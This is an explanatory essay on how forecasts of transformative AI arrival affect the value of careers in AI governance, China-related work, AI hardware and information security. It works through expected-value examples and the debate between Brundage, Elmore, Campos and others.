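# How AI timelines affect the value of work on AI governance, China policy, hardware and information security

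## AI timelines and the four kinds of work being compared

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) of a stated level of capability will arrive. People who want the arrival of very powerful AI to go well use timelines to decide what to work on, because some kinds of work produce results within months and others need a decade. For example, someone who graduates in 2026 might have to choose between a junior post in a government office that writes AI policy and about five years of training as a China specialist, which would include learning Mandarin, taking a further degree and living in Beijing for a time. If she chooses the training and AI transforms the world in 2028, she will still be a student during the months that matter most. If AI does so in 2045, she will have had fourteen years to use skills that very few people in AI policy have, and the policy post may look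 like the poorer choice.

The same kind of choice comes up in AI governance, China-related work, AI hardware and information security. People who work on AI risk disagree about how much AI timelines should change the ranking of these four.

### Dates, distributions and milestones

Most of the debate concerns transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so a timeline is best expressed as a probability distribution over dates, and a single year taken from it can mislead. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later clarified that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians (the years by which they thought arrival as likely as not) were somewhat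 later. The medians were later because AI could arrive very late but cannot arrive in the past, which skews the distribution. "Short timelines" are distributions with most of their probability on early arrival, and "long timelines" are those with most of it on late arrival.

Even one well-informed person's forecast will usually span a wide range. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the variation in their experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to disagreement between experts.

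Forecasters also choose different milestones, which makes them look further apart than they are. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, gives dates for an Automated Coder, which exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The same group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two harder milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, exists once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This is close to what many writers call automated AI research, in which AI systems do all the research and engineering that improves AI. The second, a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

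Other forecasts use different tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate geopolitical forecasts). Under the panel's definition, "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) must be on sale, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A question on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, covers the "first general AI system", which must also have robotic abilities, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the criteria. Because the tests differ, forecasts with dates decades apart could all be correct. For example, a company could automate its own research in 2027 with AI that costs too much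 to run to meet the institute's definition and lacks the robotic abilities required by the Metaculus question.

One forecaster who commented on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected the Automated Coder sooner than Eli Lifland, one of its authors, but TED-AI later, so which of them has shorter timelines depends on the milestone. Vaguer predictions are even harder to compare. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* has to establish what the AI company Anthropic means by "powerful AI" before arguing that the prediction will probably fail.

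### What people in the four fields do

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, lists all four kinds of work among its AI-focused career paths.

People in AI governance write and apply the rules for how companies build and release AI. In government, they draft bills, turn statutes into technical standards, test models and advise ministers. Inside AI companies, they write the policies that say which precautions each capability requires, and they judge whether a model has reached that capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when its capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's own research work is a plausible cause.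 Governance work includes setting that threshold and judging whether it has been met. Cotra thinks it has, while Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

China-related work includes research on Chinese AI policy, technical safety research at Chinese companies and universities, translation, and the slow work of helping officials and scientists on both sides understand each other well enough to reach agreements. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* warns that jobs based in China are hard to do well without strong Chinese and familiarity with the culture, which take years to acquire. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has suggested that long stays in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make an American security clearance harder to get.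 If the graduate takes her second option, she may therefore be unable to move later into some jobs in her first.

AI hardware experts know how firms design, manufacture and sell the chips that supply compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Some of them advise governments on which chips to restrict and how smugglers evade the restrictions. Others estimate how much compute a company or country has, or design hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into chips that let an outside party check compliance with rules on the chips' use or location, or enforce those rules.

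Information security specialists protect AI companies against theft and sabotage. The most valuable thing they protect is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They plan for thieves such as criminals, foreign intelligence services and dishonest employees, and since 2026 they have also needed to plan for AI agents. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was yet secure against current AI agents, though it said the weights alone might be more secure.

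### The value of an option across possible dates

To compare such different jobs, take each date on which AI might arrive, ask how much good the job would do in that case, weight the answer by the probability of the date, and add up the results. In symbols, the value V of an option o is

V(o) = Σₜ p(t) × g(o, t)

where p(t) is the probability that AI arrives at date t and g(o, t) is the good that the option does if it arrives then. The sum needs one more term for the case in which transformative AI never comes.

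Some invented scores for the graduate show the rule at work.

| Good done if AI arrives in | 2028 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy job now | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Five years of China training | 0 | 6 | 12 |

If she gives the three dates probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the policy job scores 1.0 + 1.2 + 1.0 = 3.2 and the China training scores 0 + 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2. The training scores higher even though it is useless in the most likely case. With probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, the policy job scores higher, with 2.45 against 1.5.

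The zero in the table comes from lead time, the time between starting a piece of work (including any training) and its first useful effect. The other entries measure leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a given date, regardless of how likely that date is. Separating leverage from probability matters because an unlikely date can still deserve most of a person's attention if her work would do far more good in that case.

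Neglectedness and tractability help determine g. A field is neglected when few people and resources are devoted to it, which makes an additional person more valuable. 80,000 Hours guesses that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide work full-time on AI governance and that fewer than 100 of them work on coordination between China and the West. These are rough figures, partly from 2021, and the field has grown since. On these figures, one newcomer adds at least 1% to the smaller group and perhaps only 0.1% to the larger. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of added effort produces. Low tractability can cancel the advantage of neglectedness, since a hundredth person achieves little if the two governments don't want to agree. 80,000 Hours says it is highly uncertain about tractability here. It expects the median person who goes into China–West coordination to have little impact, because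 they must be in the right place when decisions are made, judge those decisions well, and face a problem that is solvable but would not have solved itself. It still recommends the path for some people because the impact could be very large in the rare cases where all these conditions hold, so g is an average over both lucky and unlucky outcomes.

Career capital (skills, credentials, contacts and standing that raise a person's later impact) adds value mostly in the late columns. It can also carry over between options. For example, if AI coordination fails, a China specialist can still work on other problems in which China matters.

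In the formula, p(t) stays the same whatever the graduate does, which is nearly true for one person's career. But a campaign for a law that slows AI development aims to change the dates, so the value of such work depends on how both p and g change.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
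| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI, as the institute defines it | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus, undated copy of its question list | First weakly general AI system | 3 September 2027 | None |
| Metaculus, undated copy of its question list | First general AI system | 8 November 2030 | None |

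The institute's dates for AGI assume that most of its panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance and, if it happens, puts the median date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without the condition, the chances fall to about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds year is later than 2050. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers. A graduate who trusted them would expect to finish her China training in 2031, years before AGI.

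The panel may tend to underestimate the pace of AI progress. Experts and superforecasters were asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, and both groups' median forecasts were about three and a half hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compared five groups of forecasters and found that all five had shortened their estimates in recent years, though none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable. Forecasts have moved less uniformly since then. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Of those who answered both times, 15% raised their answer by more than one point on a ten-point scale and 11% lowered it by more than one. Longterm Wiki's summary,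 written when OpenAI's o3 was a current model, gives a Metaculus median of mid-2030 for the first general AI system. Copies of the question page saved on Longterm Wiki show that the median had moved later, to April 2033, by 26 February 2026, and then earlier, to September 2032, by 15 March.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also changed direction. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his earlier by a similar amount. A commenter on their April update had moved slightly later after further thought.

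In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported dates only slightly earlier than before, using a better model. Their preferred method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. The group's dates assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it.

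The large change in timelines came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of an effect that large by then had been less than 4%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as moving his own median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030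 to 2027.

Cotra explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would take a large increase in research labour. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Because the easy ideas are found first, she puts the required increase near tenfold, not far from the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally reported for themselves. If the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

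This relies heavily on a report that readers cannot check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Staff may also overrate their own productivity. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mowshowitz thinks shorter timelines are the right response but still puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

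Naam goes much further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using internal data published by OpenAI and Google, he argues that AI manages far shorter tasks on real research work, which is messier than any benchmark, than the forecasts assume. He also says the gap widened at OpenAI between June and October. He uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company has not released any in comparable detail, while METR's report covers only Anthropic. Anthropic may have pulled ahead of the other two companies, or its index may overstate what its models add to real research. There is too little published evidence to tell which.

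## The view that priorities hardly depend on timelines

One response to forecasts that differ by decades is to choose work that would be worth doing under any plausible timeline. Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, argued for this in July 2022 in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (Brundage, 2022). He was writing for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and often discuss AI timelines.

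### Brundage's argument

His main premise is that most of the right actions are the same over a reasonable range of dates. He accepted that AGI in one year and AGI in a hundred years would call for different plans. Between those extremes, he thought that people should make progress as fast as possible on:

- norms about which AI research to publish
- more rigorous assessment and management of the risks from AI systems
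- dialogue between developers, so that each doesn't have to reinvent the others' safety assessments
- getting competent, well-intentioned people into companies and governments
- starting serious regulation
- basic safety and policy research

Some of this work is useful both now and later. A company that manages the risks of its current models well prevents harm and gets practice for managing more dangerous future models.

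He also thought that better estimates would be hard to get and would change little. By 2022, surveys of researchers and several government reports already treated AGI this century as a serious possibility. Anyone still unconvinced was unlikely to be moved by slightly more of the same evidence, and governments often act without a consensus anyway. For example, Brundage and his colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at generating language and images between 2020 and 2022, but this "didn't help us prepare that much". Somebody still had to analyse each system once it existed, coordinate with other organisations and alert the people who had ignored the forecasts.

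Finally, working on timelines takes time away from action. Brundage estimated that people had spent at least dozens of person-years on the question, and possibly hundreds or thousands, though he said he didn't know how much time people were spending on it when he wrote.

The first premise matters most, because if the right actions did vary with the date, even a poor estimate would be worth having. Some evidence for the premise comes from people who disagree sharply about the pace of AI. In November 2025, Lifland, Kokotajlo and another member of the *AI 2027* team wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor 2025) in Asterisk with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to bring gradual growth like that from earlier technologies. A machine-written abstract of the article lists independent audits, transparency from developers and government capacity to track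 AI among the policies it recommends. The five writers set out to find agreement, so their list doesn't show how far they differ on other policies or on how much to spend on each.

Several readers objected to Brundage's own list, but their objections don't undermine the claim about timelines, because a policy can be equally bad however soon transformative AI arrives. One reader doubted that regulation could do more than slow the field down, and another expected it to misfire. Brundage himself raised a more relevant problem. David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology, observed that governments lack information if they act early and find the technology hard to change if they act late. A government has time to wait and learn if transformative AI is thirty years away, but not if it is two years away. Brundage endorsed Collingridge's solution of adopting reversible policies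 and adjusting them. This approach suits an audit requirement, which a legislature can amend, better than it suits a treaty that took years to negotiate.

Brundage's exception for very early arrival has also become more important. Arrival in one year was an extreme case in 2022, but Lifland's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is now about a year away. Anyone who gives Lifland's forecast some weight has to plan for the case that Brundage set aside.

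John Wentworth made a similar claim about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2022). He estimated that researchers could test and deploy their best current idea in about 18 months and that training new researchers might take up to five years, so timelines should change what the field does only if they are about that short. By that standard, it hardly matters whether AGI is ten or thirty years away, but a forecast that AI research will be automated in 2027 is relevant.

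### Elmore's case for a pause

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns through protests and lobbying for an indefinite pause on developing the most advanced models until it is safe to proceed. In April 2025, she argued in *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025) that an intervention is "probably too finicky to be working on in the first place" if every small change in the forecasts matters to it. She thinks a pause avoids this problem because the case for it doesn't depend on exactly how far AI has advanced since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

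Elmore had seen people abandon projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which was usually worse. They were treating the median date as a deadline. This ignores the good a project does before it peaks and the 50% chance that the true date is later than the median.

Her own argument still relies on a rough timeline, because it starts from the claim that the risk is "too high and too close". Someone who expected transformative AI in 2070 could agree that the risk is high but oppose a pause now, arguing that it would give up decades of benefits to avert a danger that people could handle better later. A pause therefore makes sense across a range of early dates, but the case for it is much less clear if transformative AI is decades away.

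People also disagree about when to ask for a pause. In a comment on Elmore's post, David Kristoffersson cited the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest and a pause would matter most. Elmore replied that nobody can time a campaign so precisely, and that hers would gain influence with time and conversation. Another commenter quoted research finding that American presidents' victories in Congress make later victories easier. This supports Elmore only if her campaign wins something. A movement that spends ten years asking for a pause without getting one might build support or make the idea look hopeless, and we can't tell which from research on presidents' victories.

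### Decisions that turn on the date

In his replies to Brundage, Shulman argued that some interventions, such as supporting a preferred AI company, investing in chip production or spending heavily on American politics, could use up nearly all the funds available to effective altruists. Whether they are worth the cost depends directly on the probability of powerful AI within a given period. If a result is useful only when powerful AI arrives within ten years, doubling that probability doubles the amount worth paying for the result.

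Brundage replied that funding a company might make sense on longer timelines too, because it could shape norms and policies along the way. But he said he would probably mention such spending as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the post. Wentworth was more skeptical of buying up the chip supply. He expected chip makers to raise their prices within months and their output within about two years, and new firms to enter the market within about five. The purchase would then make sense only if AI were due within roughly five years, so this decision does depend on timelines, but only on whether they are that short.

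Shulman also pointed out that AI timelines reduce the value of slow projects. If a technology will take 30 years to develop and the median date for AGI is 20 years away, the chance that it is ready before AGI is below 50%. Assuming the technology is useless after AGI, it is worth less than half of what it would otherwise be.

The commenter tlevin gave Elmore a list of more ordinary decisions:

| What the date determines | Decision it affects |
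|---|---|
| Whether the current US administration makes the key choices | Which politicians to approach, and how |
| Whether the people who make them will remember what others said in 2025 | Public communication or research |
| Whether there is time to train first | Graduate school or a job now |
| How soon the key choices come | Whether a philanthropist spends or saves |
| How similar the most important models will be to today's | How useful present safety research is |

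The first row applies even to a campaign for a pause. Another commenter suggested that people who specialise in influencing one party should lean further towards Republicans the more likely they think AI is to arrive by January 2029. He gave the Democrats about an even chance of holding the presidency after that.

One of Brundage's readers agreed that broad goals hardly depend on timelines but said that many specific actions do. Policy careers tend to have their impact late, so they look worse relative to technical research as timelines shorten. A safety researcher said he would scale up the best existing methods if AI were 5 years away, look for new concepts if it were 10, and mentor others and build up the field if it were 20. He thought the ratio between timelines mattered more than the difference in years, so 5 years versus 10 would change his work a great deal, but 20 versus 25 would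 hardly affect it. Simeon Campos later went further, answering Brundage with separate strategies for AI arriving before and after 2030.

Elmore conceded much of this for individuals, calling career planning "one of the better reasons to engage with timelines". She added that people often apply them badly. Some who came to her for advice had ruled out a PhD because they assumed they could have no impact before finishing it, though a PhD student often has an income, some authority, and time to organise other students.

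### Brundage's change of mind

In October 2024, Brundage left OpenAI to work on AI policy independently. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he repeated that many of the right policy actions are "fairly independent of the exact timeline". But he had changed his mind about forecasting, because he now thought most policymakers won't act unless they see the situation as urgent. If it is urgent, or could become so, he argued, someone has to explain why credibly. He compared AI to pandemic preparedness, about which there were many warnings before COVID.

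The pandemic comparison supports only part of Brundage's case. Governments did neglect general warnings about pandemics, but that doesn't show whether a forecast with dates would have worked better. Brundage thought policy might still move slowly even if forecasting became very rigorous, so he wanted to study why some issues come to seem urgent and others don't.

Legislatures are slow, so advocates have a reason to start early. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to something as capable as a country full of geniuses. He recalls that people who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw a fairly mundane technology. They could have learned from a forecast what the products didn't show. Tlevin likewise thought that empirical work on forecasts had already led people in government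 to pay attention to AGI when they would otherwise have been busy with other problems.

Elmore thinks timelines are a poor tool for persuading the public or elites, because they create panic and invite people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence. A forecast that turns out too early may also make its author easier to ignore next time. These are reasons to give ranges and explain the evidence behind them, but advocates still need to show a busy minister why AI should come before her other work.

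### Right policies and the best use of one more person

People in this debate conflate the claim that the right policies are the same regardless of timelines with the claim that the best use of one more person's effort is the same. David Manheim made the first claim in reply to Elmore's post, arguing that for policy on mass unemployment or existential risk, the difference between five and seven years is immaterial because "the needed policies are identical". He added that there are important political differences, and those can change what a person should do.

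A small addition to the formula in the previous section separates the two. If a person works towards a policy, the good that option o does when AI arrives at date t is

g(o, t) = W(o) × Δq(o, t)

where W(o) is the value of having the policy in force when AI arrives, and Δq(o, t) is how much the person's work raises the probability that it is in force by then. According to the first claim, W stays the same for every t. But Δq can still change with t, because it depends on how long she must train, who is in office and how many others are already doing the work.

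Suppose an audit law is worth 10 and an agreement between the US and China is worth 30, regardless of when AI arrives. The graduate can start working on the law now, or train first and then work on the agreement. The figures below are invented, and they overstate what one person can do.

| Option | AI arrives in 2028 | AI arrives in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the audit law | 10 × 1% = 0.1 | 10 × 2% = 0.2 |
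| Train, then work on the agreement | 30 × 0% = 0 | 30 × 2% = 0.6 |

The agreement is the more valuable policy whichever date AI arrives, but if AI arrives in 2028, the graduate does more good by working on the law. Assuming these are the only two possible dates, she should work on the law when she thinks the probability of 2028 is above 80%, and train when she thinks it is below 80%.

Brundage's views fit this pattern, since his advice about people's effort depended heavily on his timeline even though much of his list of policies did not. In October 2024 he repeated that many policy actions hardly depend on the date. Two months later, he argued in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that AI better than humans in nearly every cognitive domain was almost certain within a few years. He told people who could help with governance to do so immediately or within months, "not planning for ways to have an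 impact several years from now".

The example also explains why Elmore can be right about frequent updates. If a new forecast moves the graduate's probability for 2028 from 40% to 60%, her choice stays the same, but a move from 70% to 90% reverses it. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours similarly replied to Elmore that people shouldn't change their plans every month, but he thought timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reconsider their plans.

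Todd also thought that many people should keep building influence for the 2030s, because investing in career capital, organisations or a movement can multiply a person's leverage by about ten. With a tenfold gain, training is worth twice as much as immediate work even if there is only a 20% chance that it is useful in time (0.2 × 10 = 2). With a threefold gain and the same odds, it is worth only 0.6 times as much. Todd gave no data for the tenfold figure, so someone in the graduate's position may learn more by asking people in the field how much their training added than by reading another forecast.

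## The view that arrival before or after 2030 calls for different strategies

Five months after Brundage's post, Siméon Campos agreed with many of its points but rejected its main premise. In *AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, 2022), he argued that governance work should look very different if AGI is five to ten years away than if it is fifteen to twenty. Amber Dawn Ace drafted the post from his explanation of the ideas, and he then partly rewrote it.

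Campos chose 2030 as the dividing line because the year was easy to remember. He added that the sooner someone expects AGI, the more likely his points about early arrival are to hold. He attached a percentage to every claim and said he expected to revise many of them.

### Campos's claims and what his percentages mean

His expectations about the world were:

| If AGI arrives before 2030 | If AGI arrives after 2030 |
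|---|---|
| An organisation already trying to build AGI builds it (85%) | More companies compete to build it (90%) |
| Compute is still centralised (60%) | There are more suppliers of compute (90%) |
| National policy has no strong positive effect (70%) | Some governments compete to build it (80%) |
| The best strategies have more variance (75%) | China is more likely to lead than before 2030 (85%) |

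From these he derived the strategies that each date favours:

| More promising if AGI arrives before 2030 | More promising if AGI arrives after 2030 |
|---|---|
| Promote a security mindset in AI companies (85%) | Build up the community in general (90%) |
| Reach out to senior researchers and highly motivated young people (80%) | Build an AI safety community in China (80%) |
| Beware of large-scale coordination (80%) | Coordinate with national governments (65%) |
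| Focus on corporate governance (75%) | |
| Avoid publicising the risk to the general public (60%) | |

Campos used "security mindset" to mean that developers take the dangers of AI seriously. His list doesn't include protecting model weights from theft, the fourth kind of work compared here.

Each percentage in the strategy table is his confidence that the strategy is more promising under the date at the top of its column than under the other date. It is not the chance that the strategy works. With g again standing for the good that an option does, his 80% for China means roughly

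P[ g(China community, after 2030) > g(China community, before 2030) ] = 80%

A strategy could score 90% on this measure and still be nearly useless under both dates. The percentages also can't be used to rank strategies within a column, so the higher score for a security mindset (85%) than for corporate governance (75%) doesn't show that promoting a security mindset does more good.

Misha Yagudin commented on the post that the size of the difference mattered more than Campos's confidence that it existed. A safety community in China might do 5% more good if AGI arrives late, or ten times as much. Someone deciding whether to learn Mandarin needs to know which, but Campos gave no estimate. Campos replied that he had hesitated between giving vague percentages and giving none. He kept them because they showed how confident he was and made it easier for people to disagree with him.

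Readers can misread the 85% for China in the same way. Campos was fairly sure that China's chance of leading would grow with time, but he gave Chinese companies a 35% chance of catching up with Western ones by 2035.

### Why the date would change the work

Much of the argument depends on how many organisations could build AGI. Campos counted fewer than 15 companies working on it in 2022. Building very large models takes accumulated expertise, including internal code libraries and many small tricks, so he thought a new organisation was unlikely to catch up within a couple of years. He considered OpenAI and DeepMind the most likely to build AGI first, followed by the large technology companies and then recently founded companies.

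With so few candidates, approaching each one is feasible. A researcher at a leading company who starts to take the risks seriously may do more work on alignment and less on making models more capable. If that company builds the first AGI, the AGI is also more likely to be aligned. But Campos thought that more than 50 companies might be competing by 2030. If 50 companies were equally likely to succeed, a reformed company would have a 2% chance of building the first AGI, compared with about 7% if there were 15.

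Campos applied similar reasoning to compute, arguing that it is easier to get safety mechanisms built into chips while only a few firms make the chips and the machines that produce them. One reader pointed out that it takes years to design such mechanisms, get governments to require them, and install them in enough chips to matter, so they may not be ready before the supply becomes less concentrated. He answered that some compute governance, such as monitoring large training runs, needs no new hardware.

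He expected governments to enter the competition later because they are slow to recognise what AGI could do. In his view, American politicians would act on extreme risks only with strong public support, and opinion would probably take more than seven years to shift that far. He also set a high standard for a "strong" policy, such as requiring companies to keep their most advanced models isolated from outside networks during training. After 2030, a government might be building AGI itself, which would make it more useful to have civil servants, politicians and recognised experts who understand the risks.

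Haydn Belfield, a policy researcher, replied that governments can direct a technology without building it. He wrote that in the 1990s and 2000s, people expected private companies to lead in cyber weapons and cyber defence. Private contractors and criminals did much of the work, but the major states came to fund and direct much of it and were responsible for the largest attacks. Belfield thought it very unlikely that governments would leave advanced AI alone.

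Campos agreed that governments might have a lot of influence, most of it bad by default, and that preventing their worst decisions would be valuable. But he expected weak rules, because on any issue that attracts wide attention, governments tend to do the least that will satisfy voters and other important groups. That expectation is hard to reconcile with his post. If American politicians take strong measures only when the public cares, but respond weakly whenever it does, more time won't help much. The same reasoning would count against working with governments after 2030, which he recommended with only 65% confidence.

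The other recommendations depend mainly on lead time. An undergraduate who becomes interested in AI safety today may do her best work many years from now, and before then she may recruit others who recruit still more. Early AGI would leave no time for this growth, so in that case Campos preferred people who could contribute within a few years. He guessed that winning over a senior researcher was at least ten times as valuable over the next five years as winning over a junior one, though much harder.

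Building a safety community in China is more valuable if AI timelines are long, because relationships take years to build and a Chinese developer is more likely to matter later. Campos advised against presenting AI governance as a contest between the US and China, because Chinese developers might then dismiss safety as something that "domineering Americans" want to impose on them.

His warning about large-scale coordination still allowed for it. He told people whose plans for early AGI relied on many actors to start building coalitions within the next few years and to prefer actors who move quickly. He has since asked for such coordination himself. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (Campos and Touzet, 2025) calls for a return to international cooperation and cites the 1955 Geneva conference, where countries shared technical knowledge about civilian nuclear power. That exchange helped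 create a forum for discussing nuclear governance during the Cold War.

When Campos wrote, "before 2030" meant within about seven years, and it now means within about three. For slow work, the number of years left matters more than the calendar year. If seven years is too short to change national policy, as he argued, then his advice for early arrival now applies to any date up to about 2033. The claims about competitors do depend on the calendar year, because they depend on how many companies and governments are competing by then.

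### Taking more risk when time is short

Campos thought that short timelines should make people, especially funders, more willing to accept variance. Suppose a funder badly wants a certain organisation to exist, but the available founders are good rather than ideal. The funder should probably wait a couple of years for better founders if AGI is coming after 2030, but go ahead if it is coming sooner. Short timelines also give an organisation that wants to enter AI governance less reason to wait until it understands the field better.

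In a footnote, he explained that accepting variance means tolerating both a greater risk of harm and a greater chance of missing the best option. His examples support only the second. Good but imperfect founders might achieve less than better ones would, but that is different from doing harm. The invented scores below show how much the difference matters.

| Funder's choice | AGI arrives early | AGI arrives late |
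|---|---|---|
| Fund now, no lasting harm | 4 | 4 |
| Fund now, lasting harm | 4 | −2 |
| Wait for better founders | 0 | 8 |

Let p be the probability that AGI arrives early. If the organisation does no lasting harm, funding it now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 8(1 − p), so funding it now is better when p is above 50%. Suppose instead that it would damage the reputation of AI governance for years, which matters only if AGI arrives late. Funding it now is then worth 4p − 2(1 − p), which is better than waiting only when p is above about 71%.

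Another commenter, alexrjl, made a similar objection and was "extremely worried" by plays for variance. He thought they usually look good only to people who are far too confident about the date, because the gains if AI moves quickly don't make up for the losses if it doesn't. He also mentioned adverse selection and the unilateralist's curse. A funder with unusually low standards will tend to receive the projects that more careful funders turned down. And if any one of twenty people can launch a risky project alone, whoever launches it will probably be the person who most overestimates it.

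Campos disagreed. He expected funders to be too cautious, because in most other fields it is better to wait a couple of years for better founders. He accepted that his advice wasn't good for everyone and said he had included it because people in AI governance were too averse to risk. His argument is a reasonable case for funding imperfect projects sooner. It is much weaker for projects that could discredit the field or provoke a bad law, because a funder would need to be quite sure that AGI is coming early to justify the risk.

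### Planning around a single date

Alexrjl's broader complaint was that Campos wrote as if a person had one timeline, such as five to ten years, when nobody can know the date that precisely. He thought moving someone's median by two years would change their probability of AGI arriving by any given year only a few percentage points.

A small shift in timelines changes the probability of arrival by a given date less when the distribution is broad than when it is narrow. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a broad distribution. Their probabilities rise by less than two points a year between 2039 and 2050, so a two-year shift changes them by about four points. Lifland's distribution is narrower, and his change of median in November 2026 raised his probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2030 from roughly even to considerably higher.

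alexrjl suggested asking which strategies will turn out to have helped if AGI arrives in 2030, instead of what a person with short timelines should do. The answers supply the entries for the weighted sum described earlier. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, also combines leverage with probability, and accepts that short and long timelines call for different strategies.

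Campos agreed about funders and the wider movement. Although his own timelines were fairly short, he wanted funders to hedge against long ones, for example by paying for AI safety work in China. For individuals and even organisations, he thought preparing for every date would take too many resources. He thought they should instead choose a year by which they want to have solved their part of the problem and plan for the world they expect then.

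A person has to specialise, because she can't study in Beijing and work in an American policy office at the same time. But she should still use the whole distribution to choose her specialty. If the graduate in the first example had planned only for the most likely year, she would have taken the policy job, although the China training scored higher overall. Campos's advice works better after that choice, when someone who has decided to train can ask what she needs to finish by, say, 2033.

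### Whether companies accept costly rules voluntarily

Campos's preference for corporate governance before 2030 assumes that companies can be persuaded to make themselves safer. One reader objected that companies rarely adopt expensive controls because activists ask them to. They usually do so when a powerful state requires them for selling in its market, or threatens fines and prison. The reader allowed that persuasion might work at a well-funded laboratory that doesn't yet need to make a profit, but said it would not work at an ordinary AI startup, which is under pressure to cut corners.

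If this is right, national policy and corporate governance complement each other. Someone inside a company can write a good safety policy, but the company may drop it when a competitor gets ahead unless a law requires it. And a law needs people inside companies who know how to carry it out.

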